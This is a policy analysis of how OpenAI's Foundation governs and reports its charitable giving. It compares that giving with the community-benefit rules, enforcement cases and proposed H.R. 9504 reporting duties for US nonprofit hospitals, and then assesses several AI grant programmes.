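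The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that each foundation was governed separately from the company that had produced its money. The HealthCare Foundation received shares in WellPoint, the new for-profit insurer, but its job was to sell them and pass 80 percent of the proceeds to the Endowment. The insurer's managers could not choose the grants, and the foundations' directors did not have to consider the insurer's business when making them.

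Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that these cases established that nonprofit assets belong to the public and need independent governance. She and other critics think OpenAI's restructuring abandoned this model. In January 2026, the OpenAI Foundation still shared all but one of its directors with the company.

Under the California model, the foundations gave up any say in how the insurers treated their customers, a drawback the model's admirers mention less often. That was tolerable because money alone can do a lot for Californians' health. OpenAI's charitable purpose concerns how the company develops AI, which is why many of the same critics fought the 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control. A full separation on the California model would have given them an independent grantmaker but ended the nonprofit control they wanted to keep.

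### One set of directors or two

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defends the arrangement by pointing out that the nonprofit's stake, and so its giving, grows as the company succeeds. That is a reason for the nonprofit to own shares, but it would apply equally to a foundation with entirely different directors.

A better defence is that shared directors let the charity steer the company. People who sit on both boards hear about a new model long before the public does, and can object early enough to make a difference. Outsiders who meet four times a year would depend on what the company's managers chose to tell them. This argument is strongest on safety, where the attorneys general require the company's directors to put the mission first.

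Sharing directors with OpenAI doesn't work when the Foundation makes grants. If the Foundation wants to provide tutoring software to poor schools and a rival's product is cheaper and better, a director who also sits on OpenAI's board has to choose between the pupils' interest and a sale for OpenAI, or will at least appear to. Selling shares raises the same problem, since a large sale by the Foundation could lower the price at which OpenAI raises money. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", and shared directors make that charge hard to rebut even when a grant is good.

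The Novo Nordisk Foundation shows that a charity can control a company without sharing its whole board. It holds about 28 percent of the drug company's shares, close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent, but about 77 percent of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board is not fully independent of the company, although OpenAI's critics describe it that way. In November 2025 the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of Novo Nordisk, which he had run as chief executive until 2016. He took over because the foundation was dissatisfied with the company's board and used its votes to replace much of it. Most of the directors of the two boards were still different people. If the same people had sat on both, they would have had to vote themselves off the company's board.

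The OpenAI Foundation could keep its power to appoint the company's directors, keep a few people on both boards to share information, and leave decisions on grants and share sales to directors with no role at the company. The attorneys general asked only for one more foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board, to be added within a year.

### What OpenAI's advisers recommended

In April 2025 OpenAI appointed a commission of outsiders to advise on what its charity should do. Its members included Dolores Huerta, the labour organiser, and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, noted that the announcement came a week after the petition to California's attorney general, whose approval OpenAI needed.

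She also quoted a post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who wrote that the effort would "put powerful AI tools in the hands of nonprofits". He wrote this before the commission had reported, which invites the suspicion that OpenAI had chosen its answer before asking what people needed.

The commissioners seem to have worked independently. They chose whom to meet and spent three months hearing from more than 500 people and 100 organisations. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) recommended much more than software:

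- an emergency fund, with fast grants for local groups that had lost their funding
- regional hubs, made up of trusted local institutions, to help set priorities for grants
- strict conflict-of-interest rules and guaranteed funding from the company
- public records of where grants went and how public comments had changed decisions
- term limits for staff who award grants
- an independent report card after a year on how OpenAI and its competitors had done

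The commission wanted the nonprofit to be insulated from the company and the nonprofit's directors to be loyal above all to the mission. It did not ask for two boards with different members, which was the critics' main demand.

Many of the people the commission consulted had a stake in the outcome because they ran nonprofits, and nonprofits would receive the grants. PICO California, a network of religious and community groups quoted in the report, later received $450,000. Hospitals have the same problem when they consult local charities. The remedy is to consult more people who will never apply for a grant. The commission acknowledged that some communities distrusted its process.

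The commission's recommendations did not bind OpenAI, as Newsday reported, and the commission later disbanded. Some of its advice led to a $50 million fund for community groups. But when OpenAI restructured, it promised 500 times as much, $25 billion, for health and AI risks. Although the commission had mentioned health and safety, its three main priorities were economic opportunity, public understanding of AI, and a more democratic kind of philanthropy.

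OpenAI may have had good reasons for its choice. A cure helps patients everywhere, and meetings with Americans are a poor guide to what the rest of the world needs. But a hospital would have had to publish a plan that addressed each significant need or explained why it didn't, and OpenAI could do the same in a few pages.

### Choosing among eight billion people

Unlike "all of humanity," a hospital's community has a boundary, though it may be hard to define, and a health official or a tenants' group can speak for part of it. Humanity has no representative, and the closest thing in law is Delaware's attorney general, whom about a million people elect. The commission recognised that AI affects the whole world but consulted only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's population.

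There are at least four ways to choose who benefits.

| Rule | Who comes first | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The world's poorest people, mostly in Africa and South Asia | Most American workers, schools and nonprofits |
| Harm suffered | Workers who lose jobs to AI, and perhaps people whose writing or data trained it | Very poor people whom AI has hardly affected |
| Equal share | Nobody, since everyone gets the same | Nobody, though each share may be tiny |
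| Country | Residents of the countries that receive the money | Everyone else |

**Equal shares** are the most literal reading of "all". They need no committee to judge who deserves help, but the sums are too small at present. The $1 billion that the Foundation pledged in March 2026 comes to about 12 cents for each person on Earth, which is less than it would cost to send. Its whole stake, at the October 2025 value, comes to about $16 each. Equal shares would become practical only with profits on the scale of the windfall clause. If a company gave away $1.2 trillion in a year, each person would get about $145, which is a lot to someone living on $3 a day.

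The commission leaned towards using **harm** to decide who should benefit. It suggested trying an AI dividend, a regular payment to residents, in a tribal or rural area where automation had displaced workers. It also reported that someone at a listening session asked whether people could receive some of the money made from their data. But harm is hard to trace. A translator who loses clients may not know which company's model replaced her, or whether she would have lost the work in a recession anyway.

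The larger objection is that a company that pays for damage it caused is settling a debt, not sharing its gains. If the OpenAI Foundation pays instead, charitable money spares the company's shareholders a cost, as may have happened with RAISE US. Companies should therefore make these payments themselves, and the public should not count them as charity.

Distributing benefits by **country** solves the problem of representation, because governments can speak for their people, or claim to. It also produces the largest differences between people in similar circumstances. At the October 2025 valuation, the 5 percent stake that OpenAI proposed giving the American government would be worth about $25 billion, which is about $74 for each American but only about $3 each if divided among everyone in the world. The American government is entitled to favour Americans, but a charity that exists to benefit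 humanity needs a better reason to do so than being based in the United States.

Giving according to need is the most defensible rule for charitable money, because the same sum does more for people who have less. This rule would exclude much of what AI companies and their charities now fund, including most training for American office workers. It might also exclude AI. If a village lacks clean water, the best use of a grant is probably a well, which a company that offers only AI credits can't fund.

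Supporters of AI programmes can reply that many charities already dig wells, while an AI company is unusually able to provide, for example, medical advice in a language that few doctors speak. Before designing the programme, the giver can settle the matter with the cash comparison suggested earlier for credits, offering a small group a choice between the advice and the money it would cost.

The hospital rules also help here if a giver applies them to each programme separately, because it can assess the needs of farmers in one district or deaf pupils in one country but not those of all humanity. It would have to say why it chose that group over poorer ones, and it could not define the group as people who already use its product. It would then ask the group's members what they lack before mentioning AI, and publish their answers with its reasons for anything it declined to do.

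## Reporting and enforcement

A company that publishes its costs and reasons is still reporting on itself, as nonprofit hospitals do every year on Schedule H. Federal and state officials have been checking hospitals' claims for years, with very different results depending on what they were trying to enforce.

### How the IRS reviews hospitals

The 2010 Affordable Care Act requires the IRS to review each tax-exempt hospital's community benefit activities at least once every three years. A revenue agent compares the hospital's tax return with its website, Medicare data and other public sources, without contacting the hospital. If the agent can't confirm that the hospital meets a requirement, the IRS can follow up with an audit or a compliance check, which is a limited look at records and policies.

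According to GAO, the IRS carried out more than 4,700 reviews in fiscal years 2015 to 2019 and referred almost 1,000 hospitals for audit. It also issued more than 300 written advisories and charged 40 hospitals excise taxes. Nearly all of this concerned the procedural duties that Congress added in 2010. Officials couldn't tell GAO how many hospitals the agency had referred for insufficient community benefit, because they had codes for breaches of the procedural duties but none for that. They said the IRS had not revoked any hospital's exemption for insufficient community benefit in ten years.

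GAO found 30 hospital organisations that reported no spending on community benefit on their returns for 2016, and 108 that reported less than 1 percent. Some had left that part of the form blank, so they may have given more than they reported. GAO sent the IRS a list of 37 hospitals that reported zero or negative spending. The IRS had referred 21 of them for a check or an audit, in every case because of their assistance policies or needs assessments. The other 16 met the procedural requirements, so the IRS had not referred them despite their reported spending.

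GAO recommended a clearer process for finding hospitals that give too little, but IRS reviews became much shorter instead. *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS cut its agents' questionnaire from 207 questions to 17 starting in fiscal year 2023. The average review fell from 7.5 hours in 2021 to 3.8 in 2024, and referrals for examination fell by 98 percent between 2022 and 2024. TIGTA also found that the IRS had left off 142 hospitals that belonged on its list for the three-year review cycle.

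IRS managers said that many of the old questions went beyond the review the law requires, which is a fair reading. But the remaining questions mostly concern the 1969 standard, which has no minimum and so is hard for a hospital to fail. To make up for the shorter reviews, the agency used its data to pick 45 hospitals for examination. By November 2024 it had begun 36 of these and finished none.

The remaining checks seem to work when the duty is clearly defined. In fiscal year 2024 the IRS completed 75 compliance checks on hospitals' assistance policies, and in 85 percent of them the hospital agreed to fix something, such as adding missing rules on who qualifies. An agent can see that a policy lacks an income limit, but can't tell from a return whether a hospital has benefited its community enough, because nobody has defined how much is enough.

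### The 2017 revocation

In 2017 the IRS published its first revocation of a hospital's tax exemption for breaking the 2010 rules. The letter, reproduced in the IRS's *Hospital Loses Tax-Exempt Status* (2017), describes an unnamed small rural hospital that a county agency had taken over when its previous managers got into difficulty.

The hospital had paid a consultant for a needs assessment, but only because Medicare required one for a special payment status. It never put the assessment online, though it said people could ask for a paper copy, and it never adopted a plan to meet the needs the assessment identified. Its administrators told the agent that they had neither the money nor the staff to do this every three years. They said several times that they did not need or want the exemption, which sometimes kept them out of Medicare payment arrangements. They had kept it only in case of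 old liabilities from the previous managers.

Under its regulations, the IRS weighs the size of a hospital's failure, the reason for it, whether the hospital had procedures to prevent it, and whether the hospital corrected it promptly. It excuses failures that are neither wilful nor egregious if the hospital corrects and discloses them. This case was easy because the hospital had not corrected its failure and did not intend to, so the IRS called the failure both wilful and egregious. The penalty cost the hospital little, because government bodies generally do not owe federal income tax on their income anyway.

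The law firm Bricker Graydon's *Revocation 2017-31014* cautions against using such an unusual case to predict when the IRS will revoke another hospital's exemption. Later events support that view, since the hospital whose exemption the IRS revoked in May 2025 had also asked to lose it. EY's *IRS revokes tax-exempt status of government hospital organization* (2025) notes that the hospitals in all the earlier revocations under these rules were government-run and had made the same request. On this record, the IRS has imposed revocation, its heaviest penalty under the 2010 rules, only on hospitals that requested it.

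### Why the heaviest penalty is so rare

Losing the exemption would badly hurt an ordinary nonprofit hospital. It would owe income tax, and its donors could no longer deduct their gifts. According to IRS's *Consequence of non-compliance with Section 501(r)*, its tax-exempt bonds could lose their status too. Investors who had done nothing wrong would then owe tax on the interest and could demand compensation from the hospital. If the hospital had to close or cut services, that would harm the patients the rules are meant to protect. An official who knows this will be reluctant to revoke an exemption over a thin record of charity.

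The next penalty down is a $50,000 tax for a missed needs assessment. A hospital with $1 billion in expenses saves $42 million a year if its exemption is worth 4.2 percent of them, as in the Lown Institute's 20-state estimate. The tax is about a tenth of 1 percent of that, so the hospital would barely notice it. The IRS has almost no penalties between this tax and one that could close the hospital.

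Congress has created penalties short of revoking a charity's exemption elsewhere in charity law. Since 1996, an insider who takes an excessive payment from a public charity has owed a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and much more if they don't return it, while the charity can keep its exemption. A private foundation that pays out less than its required minimum owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall. No similar tax applies to a public charity, such as a hospital, that gives too little. The IRS has sometimes negotiated settlements that let a charity keep its exemption. In 1994, Hermann Hospital in Houston kept its exemption by paying nearly $1 million and accepting limits on how it recruited doctors. A commentary on JD Supra treats the settlement as an early example of the IRS using single cases to teach the industry.

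The Lown Institute's *More than 1,900 nonprofit hospitals receive more in tax breaks* asks for financial penalties short of revocation. In it, the institute's Vikas Saini calls enforcement "practically nonexistent". He is right about enforcement of the amount hospitals give, but less so about enforcement of their procedures. A penalty equal to the shortfall would fit the offence better than either existing penalty, but measuring the shortfall would require a set minimum.

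### Four state cases

States have been more willing to enforce their rules than the federal government, partly because they can impose smaller penalties. A state can tax a hospital's land for a single year without affecting its federal exemption. Four cases, decided on different grounds, suggest which kinds of rule work.

Provena Covenant Medical Center, a Catholic hospital in Urbana, Illinois, applied for an exemption from its 2002 property tax. The exemption was worth $1.1 million, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *Illinois Supreme Court Denies Property Tax Exemption for Provena Covenant* (2010). That year the hospital gave free or discounted care to 302 of its roughly 110,000 patients. This care cost it $831,724, which was about 0.7 percent of its $113 million in revenue and about $268,000 less than the exemption was worth. According to an account posted by the law firm Proskauer, the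 hospital did not advertise its charity care, routinely billed patients and automatically sent unpaid bills to collectors.

In *Provena Covenant Medical Center v. The Department of Revenue* (2010), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's refusal to exempt the hospital from property tax. Under Illinois law, the exemption depended on whether the hospital used its property for charity, a narrower test than whether it benefited the community. Dunn (2010) reported that the lead opinion found little difference between the hospital's charity and a business writing off bad debts. Provena also argued that it lost money on Medicare and Medicaid patients, but the justices answered that it had chosen to take them. They accepted that the hospital had turned nobody away for lack of money.

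Only three justices based their decision in this case on the amount given. Two others agreed that Provena had not proved itself a charity, but thought that setting a minimum was the legislature's job. Jones Day's *Provena Covenant Medical Center v. Department of Revenue* (2010) points out that the court therefore had no single rationale for its result. The Illinois legislature set a minimum in 2012, and a hospital there now generally qualifies for a property tax exemption if its charitable services are worth at least as much as the tax it would owe.

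In 2015, the New Jersey Tax Court ruled in *AHS Hospital Corp. v. Town of Morristown* on a large nonprofit hospital's property tax exemption for 2006 to 2008. The amount of free care hardly mattered, because the test under New Jersey law was whether anyone was running the property for profit. The judge found that he could not separate the nonprofit hospital from the for-profit businesses inside it. Private doctors worked throughout the building and billed patients themselves. The hospital had also lent money to for-profit companies in the same group, and it did not prove that its executives' pay was reasonable.

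The judge left only the auditorium, the fitness centre and the visitors' garage exempt. If all nonprofit hospitals worked like this one, he wrote, they were "essentially legal fictions" for property tax purposes. The hospital later settled with the town for $15.5 million and agreed to pay tax on about a quarter of its property for ten years.

The ruling exposed nearly every nonprofit hospital in the state to the same challenge, since most have private doctors on staff. In 2021 the legislature restored the exemption and replaced the tax with a fee of $3 a day for each bed. A hospital with 500 beds pays $547,500 a year however much charity it provides, so towns get a predictable sum but the fee gives the hospital no reason to provide more charity.

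Tower Health, a nonprofit system, bought Pottstown Hospital in Pennsylvania and four others from a for-profit chain in 2017 and sought exemption from property tax. Local school districts, which lose much of the tax revenue when a hospital stops paying, challenged the exemptions. Pennsylvania requires a charity to meet five conditions, including giving away a substantial part of its services and operating "entirely free from private profit motive". In 2023 the Commonwealth Court, a state appeals court, reversed the trial judge and denied Pottstown Hospital the exemption. On the same day it ruled against three of Tower's hospitals in neighbouring Chester County.

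The judges decided these cases on profit-like conduct too, and executive pay was the main evidence. Part of the executives' bonuses depended on financial results, which the judges took as a sign of a private profit motive. This seems too strict as a general rule, since a nonprofit hospital that ignores its finances will close, and its managers need some reason to watch them. But pay is good evidence of what an organisation wants from its staff, and it is hard to fake. It would be equally useful for assessing AI programmes. If the manager of a company's free programme for schools earns a bonus for each school that later buys a licence, the bonus terms are written evidence that the programme is meant to sell licences.

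Washington's attorney general sued Providence, a large Catholic hospital system, in 2022. State law requires hospitals to give free or discounted care to patients with low incomes, and to check whether a patient may qualify before trying to collect payment. The attorney general alleged that Providence had trained staff to press patients for payment without telling them about this help, and had sent the accounts of tens of thousands of poor patients to debt collectors. He sued under the state's consumer protection law, so he did not have to challenge the hospitals' tax status.

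Providence settled in February 2024, before trial. It agreed to refund more than $20 million and forgive about $137 million in debts for nearly 100,000 patients, or roughly $1,600 each. The state's case rested on a specific duty, so it had to show only that Providence had billed people whom the law protected, not how much charity it gave overall. The refunds and debt relief went to the patients affected, whereas the money in the three property tax cases went to local governments and schools.

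Of the four, this is the best model for AI. The state could identify the patients because Washington had already specified who qualified and what the hospital had to do first. If an AI company promised free access to "those who need it," an attorney general would face the same difficulty as the Illinois justices. If it instead promised every public library in the country free use of a named model until 2030, a library could prove a breach by producing a bill for that use.

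### H.R. 9504

Schedule H is less informative than it looks. GAO found that 46 percent of hospital facilities reported their community benefit as part of a larger organisation. If a group of five hospitals reports $24 million, to use GAO's example, a reader can't tell whether all five contributed or two gave $12 million each. Hospitals also report some of the 1969 factors only in written descriptions, which are missing from the data files that the IRS releases. In response to GAO's recommendations, the IRS changed the form's instructions slightly but left the form itself unchanged.

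H.R. 9504, the Tax Exempt Hospital Transparency Act, would require more. The House Ways and Means Committee approved it 25 to 15 on 1 July 2026. The Joint Committee on Taxation describes the bill's duties in three layers.

| Who must report | What they would add to their returns |
|---|---|
| All exempt hospitals that file returns | The cost of charity care under their assistance policy, and the numbers of completed applications received, granted and denied |
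| Those with more than 100 staffed beds | Spending on each of the three most important local health needs, what the hospital did about them and with what effect, and spending on quality improvement and administration |
| Those with more than $100 million in net patient revenue | Advertising costs, split into those Medicare allows and those it doesn't, the revenue and cost of each clinical service, and figures on the 340B programme, under which drug makers sell to some hospitals at a discount |

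Hospitals in the upper two layers would also have to report most of this for each facility. Small rural hospitals with special Medicare status would face only the first layer. The bill would also require GAO to estimate how much federal income tax the 25 highest-revenue exempt hospital organisations would pay without their exemption. An earlier draft would have required hospitals to make a similar calculation themselves.

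Supporters argue that the public can't judge a bargain when it sees only one side. The House Ways and Means Committee's one-page case for the bill, *H.R. 9504, Tax Exempt Hospital Transparency Act* (2026), calls exempt health systems "sophisticated profit-seeking institutions" that provide little charity care. The Lown Institute also backs the bill, as does the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which thinks clear reports help families understand where money goes. Other backers named in the committee's *What They Are Saying* (2026) have a more direct interest. The drug industry's trade group wants restrictions on 340B discounts, which its members pay for, and a group of independent urologists competes with hospitals for patients. These supporters may still be right, but the 340B lines are probably in the bill partly because of this lobbying.

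The hospitals object mainly to cost and emphasis. The American Hospital Association's *Tax-Exempt Hospital Transparency Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would affect nearly two-thirds of all hospitals. The association objects that the bill singles out financial assistance and ignores the Medicaid shortfall, that shared overheads are hard to split among facilities, and that 340B has nothing to do with tax. The Association of American Medical Colleges says that nearly all its members would fall into the most demanding layer, and it would prefer targeted changes to Schedule H.

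These objections are strongest against the report on each clinical service. The government would first have to publish a standard list of services, and hospitals would then have to fit their accounts to it, all to produce figures of little use for judging charity. The objections are much weaker against the first layer, because a hospital that processes applications for assistance already knows how many it refused. The association's complaint about emphasis is also weak, because the Medicaid shortfall already has its own row on Schedule H.

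Application counts would still miss patients who never apply. TIGTA cites a 2019 KFF Health News report that found 45 percent of nonprofit hospitals routinely billed patients poor enough to qualify for help under the hospitals' own policies. The bills came to an estimated $2.7 billion. A hospital that hides its application form would report few applications and few refusals, and could look better than one that advertises its policy widely. Hospitals would also need to report another figure, such as the number of low-income patients they sent to collectors.

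The bill was still at the committee stage in mid-August 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Tax Exempt Hospital Transparency Act* (2026). It lapses if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Romney, Schroeder and Kwon (2026), in *House Committee Advances New Reporting Requirements for Tax-Exempt Hospitals*, expected that if it became law, most of its main provisions would take two to three years to come into force. The bill contains no new penalty for giving too little, so its effect would depend on journalists, researchers and state officials using the figures.

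### Who could challenge an AI company's claim

No agency is responsible for checking what AI companies say they share. Several have powers that might apply to a false claim, depending on who made it and how specific it was.

**State attorneys general** have the strongest powers, but mainly over charities. They can demand the OpenAI Foundation's records, sue its directors for misusing charitable assets, and enforce the conditions they attached to the 2025 restructuring. They have only general powers over an ordinary company's giving, including enforcing the consumer protection laws that Washington used against Providence.

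The IRS can audit a foundation's grants, tax insiders who take too much, and, as a last resort, revoke the foundation's exemption. It can police a taxable company's claims only on its tax return. If a company deducted $100 million for credits that cost it $12 million to provide, the IRS could refuse the deduction. If the company used the $100 million figure only in a press release, it would have broken no tax rule.

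The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. "We are building AI for everyone" is too vague to be false. "We gave $100 million to nonprofits last year" is a statement of fact, and the commission might well call it misleading if the company had given credits that cost it $12 million to supply. Showing that the claim mattered to customers would be harder, since few people choose a chatbot because its maker gives to charity. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. The commission generally has no authority over genuine nonprofits, so it could pursue OpenAI's claims more easily than the OpenAI Foundation's.

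Investors may be able to sue if a listed company misleads them. But a programme that costs 0.03 percent of a company's expenses is unlikely to affect its share price, so a false statement about it would rarely matter to a court.

**Customers and competitors** can bring private suits over false advertising. In the most relevant example, *Kasky v. Nike*, the Californian activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that its statements were part of a political debate and protected as free speech. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that a company's factual statements about its own operations could count as advertising when it made them to win customers. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, which went to a labour monitoring group. The court's reasoning fits an AI company's figures for its own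 giving well. But Kasky had not needed to show that the statements harmed him. In 2004 California's voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property, so a member of the public who merely dislikes an inflated claim would now struggle to sue there.

Recipients with a contract have the simplest claim. A school district whose written agreement promises three years of free access can sue if the company withdraws it after one. The district doesn't have to show that the access was charitable, and most of the argument would be about what the agreement says. Public announcements rarely create such rights, so recipients have good reason to ask for a signed agreement before they rely on a gift.

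### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's case tested whether a donor could do what the attorneys general had not. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He argued that the money was for a nonprofit that would develop AI openly for the public, that this created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI's leaders breached it by building a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI denied that his gifts carried any such condition and said that Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, was trying to hold back a competitor.

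Donors usually can't sue a charity over how it uses an unrestricted gift, so it was significant that a federal judge in Oakland, California, let Musk's claim go to trial in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for the charitable trust claim because he had known, or should have known, enough to sue well before he did so in 2024. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claim. Musk said he would appeal.

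The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, or whether one existed, so the case is neither approval of the restructuring nor proof of a breach. A charity can change its character over several years through steps that each look modest, and a donor who waits to see where they lead may lose the right to sue. In California the attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is longer than donors have. The public therefore depends more on two state offices, whose agreements with OpenAI also left open whether it had breached a trust.

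### A short form for AI companies

A company that wanted outsiders to believe its figures could publish them in a standard form, much as hospitals do on Schedule H. The form would need far fewer lines than H.R. 9504 would add for a large hospital. The entries below use the hypothetical $100 million credit programme from the section on cost and a few more invented figures.

| Line | Example entry | Hospital equivalent |
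|---|---|---|
| Amount promised, and amount used so far | $100 million promised, $40 million used, at list price | Budget for free care, and care given |
| Cost of serving recipients, and method | $12 million, at average cost | Cost-to-charge ratio |
| Fees and outside grants received | $2 million | Direct offsetting revenue |
| Net cost, and share of the company's total expenses | $10 million, or 0.03 percent of $34 billion | Net community benefit expense |
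| Applications received, granted and refused | 5,000 received, 2,000 granted, 3,000 refused | H.R. 9504's counts |
| Spending on publicity for the programme | $3 million | H.R. 9504's advertising costs |
| Recipients who became paying customers within a year | 300 | The marketing exclusion |
| Terms | Works only with the company's models, full price after a year, no use of recipients' data for training | The rule on referrals to other providers |

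The company should fill in the form separately for each programme. Otherwise the combined figures could hide a tiny programme for clinics behind a large one for business customers, as one hospital's charity can hide the lack of it at four others. Blank lines should count as zero, since some hospitals in GAO's sample left the main table empty and the IRS didn't always send the form back. Entries should be numbers wherever possible, in a file researchers can download.

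In the example, a reader would quickly learn that the company spent 30 cents on publicity for every dollar of net cost, that it refused three applicants in five, and that 15 percent of recipients were paying customers a year later. These figures don't prove that the programme is marketing. Some of the 300 paying customers would have bought the product anyway, and many of the refused applicants may have been ineligible. But the company would have to explain the figures, and readers could check its explanation against the next year's report.

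Companies would object most to the second line, because comparing the cost of serving users with the list price roughly reveals their margin. Hospitals have a similar worry about 340B figures, which Romney and colleagues describe as commercially and politically sensitive. An outside auditor could check the exact ratio while the company published only a range. If the range were 25 to 35 percent of list price, the $40 million of credits would have cost between $10 million and $14 million to serve, which is precise enough for the purpose.

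The form would not show whether recipients could have got the same help free from a rival, whether the credits did them any good, or who never heard about the programme. Answering those questions takes surveys of recipients and of similar organisations that did not take part. The form also could not show whether $10 million was enough, since that depends on what the company owes. If each company chose its own method for calculating average cost, comparisons between companies would be unreliable, a problem hospitals still have after more than fifteen years of Schedule H.

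No law currently requires any of this. The quickest way to start is probably for the attorneys general to ask OpenAI to include these lines in the yearly public report on its mission, which its agreements with them already require. Other companies could adopt the form voluntarily, though this would carry some legal risk because precise figures, unlike slogans, can be false. A company's willingness to take that risk would be some evidence that its figures were honest.

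## Six AI programmes judged by the tests

No AI company publishes a form like that yet, so anyone judging a programme has to work from announcements, application rules and terms of sale. The five tests are need, promotion, cost, who chose the recipients, and whether an outsider can check the programme. Three of the six programmes use money from the OpenAI Foundation, which must spend its assets for the public. The other three come from OpenAI and Anthropic, taxed companies whose obligations are roughly limited to what they have promised.

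### Cash for community groups

The People-First AI Fund makes cash grants to American nonprofits that are interested in AI. Its first open call drew nearly 3,000 applications, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In December 2025 the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 groups, about 7 percent of applicants. It later gave the remaining $9.5 million of the first $50 million to a handful of organisations, mostly in health. A second $50 million went to 163 groups in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant in the open calls rose from about $195,000 to about $307,000.

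The 2026 grants went to groups that help people with legal aid or benefits, to local arts organisations and to local newsrooms. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance gives free legal help to poor and disabled residents of Kern County, California, and is testing AI to record new clients' details. The Nashville Jazz Workshop wants to make its concert archive searchable. Some recipients serve needier people than others, but all are public charities, and few could easily raise this kind of money elsewhere.

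The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) leaves out the smallest groups by requiring most applicants to have an annual budget between $500,000 and $10 million. Community foundations can apply for money to pass on to grassroots groups, but they don't get the unrestricted grants that other recipients get.

The Foundation calls the fund "product-agnostic". Grantees can use any company's AI tools or none, and their choice does not affect who gets a grant. That is close to the definition of a product-neutral gift. But applicants must show a "genuine interest" in AI, so the fund still leans towards AI. A legal aid office that would rather hire another lawyer, for example, has a reason to emphasise AI in its application.

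That could bring OpenAI some business. If the 2026 grantees spent 5 percent of their money on AI tools and half of that went to OpenAI, the company would receive $1.25 million from a $50 million fund. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would make the fund a very inefficient way to sell software, so the gain to OpenAI looks incidental.

Costing the fund is easy because the gifts are cash. Checking the payments is also fairly easy, because the Foundation has published the grantees' names and a public charity's annual return lists each American organisation it gave more than $5,000, along with the amount. Checking the results is much harder, because a group can spend an unrestricted grant on general expenses such as rent. Charities tend to value that freedom, and it seems worth making the results harder to check.

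The Foundation also reports results that are hard to credit to AI alone. One grantee, the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, helps rural schools claim public money for pupils' mental health care. The Foundation says the Institute used AI in its back office and helped partner schools double their Medicaid revenue. Without a comparison to similar schools, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from AI.

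OpenAI's advisory commission recommended the fund, so the idea came from outside the company. It is less clear who picked the recipients, especially for the last $9.5 million, which Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* describes as "Board-directed". Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Still, the choices were not obviously self-serving. One recipient, Dollar For, helps patients apply for the charity care that hospitals are supposed to give them, and has helped more than 47,000 patients clear over $150 million in medical debt.

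### What grantees and critics think of the money

PICO California, the network of religious and community groups that received $450,000, is one of the more useful sources because it also belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that fought the company's restructuring. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the application was fairly light and that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity. PICO intends to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more.

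That is good evidence that the Foundation did not buy one critic's silence, but weaker evidence about the other 207 grantees. As part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI has also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including coalition members, for internal communications about their organising and funding. Robert Ross, who sat on OpenAI's advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing". It is reasonable to infer that a small charity hoping for a second grant would think about both facts before criticising the company.

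Some critics have used the word "grantwashing" about a separate and much smaller programme, OpenAI's late 2025 offer of $2 million for research on the harms of AI. They argued that such small grants create conflicts of interest for researchers and pre-empt independent inquiry, while leaving the largest risks unaddressed. The criticism is strong there because the researchers would be studying the funder's own industry, but it doesn't apply as easily to a legal aid office.

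It may transfer to newsrooms, which also report on AI companies. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calculates that OpenAI has distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms, some of it through the People-First fund. That is many times what Microsoft and Google have given. He urges caution but does not tell newsrooms to refuse the money, and he has no complaint about how they are spending it. He discloses that two organisations that pass on large grants from OpenAI are occasional clients of his.

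Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grantmaker, called the first round "an embarrassingly small amount of money". He was judging the total against the wealth of the foundation that gave it, and his complaint would hold even if all 208 grants had been perfect. It is therefore no reason to rate these grants lower as charity.

### Open data for medical research

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million in grants to nonprofits and universities that will create or preserve scientific datasets. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes three of the projects. OpenADMET will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, because problems with these processes are a common reason why drug candidates fail. It will also run blinded competitions to see which AI models best predict the results. CTD Commons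 will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, which companies usually keep private. The University of North Carolina will collect data on hundreds of tumours to help with personalised cancer vaccines, and will remove patients' identities before releasing the data.

There is a good argument for the need. A dataset that helps everyone a little may not be worth the cost to any single laboratory, so nobody pays for it. James Fraser, a scientist on OpenADMET's governing board, makes the same argument about problems common to all drug discovery. He may not be impartial, since he speaks for a recipient on the giver's website, but economists have long made the same point about public goods.

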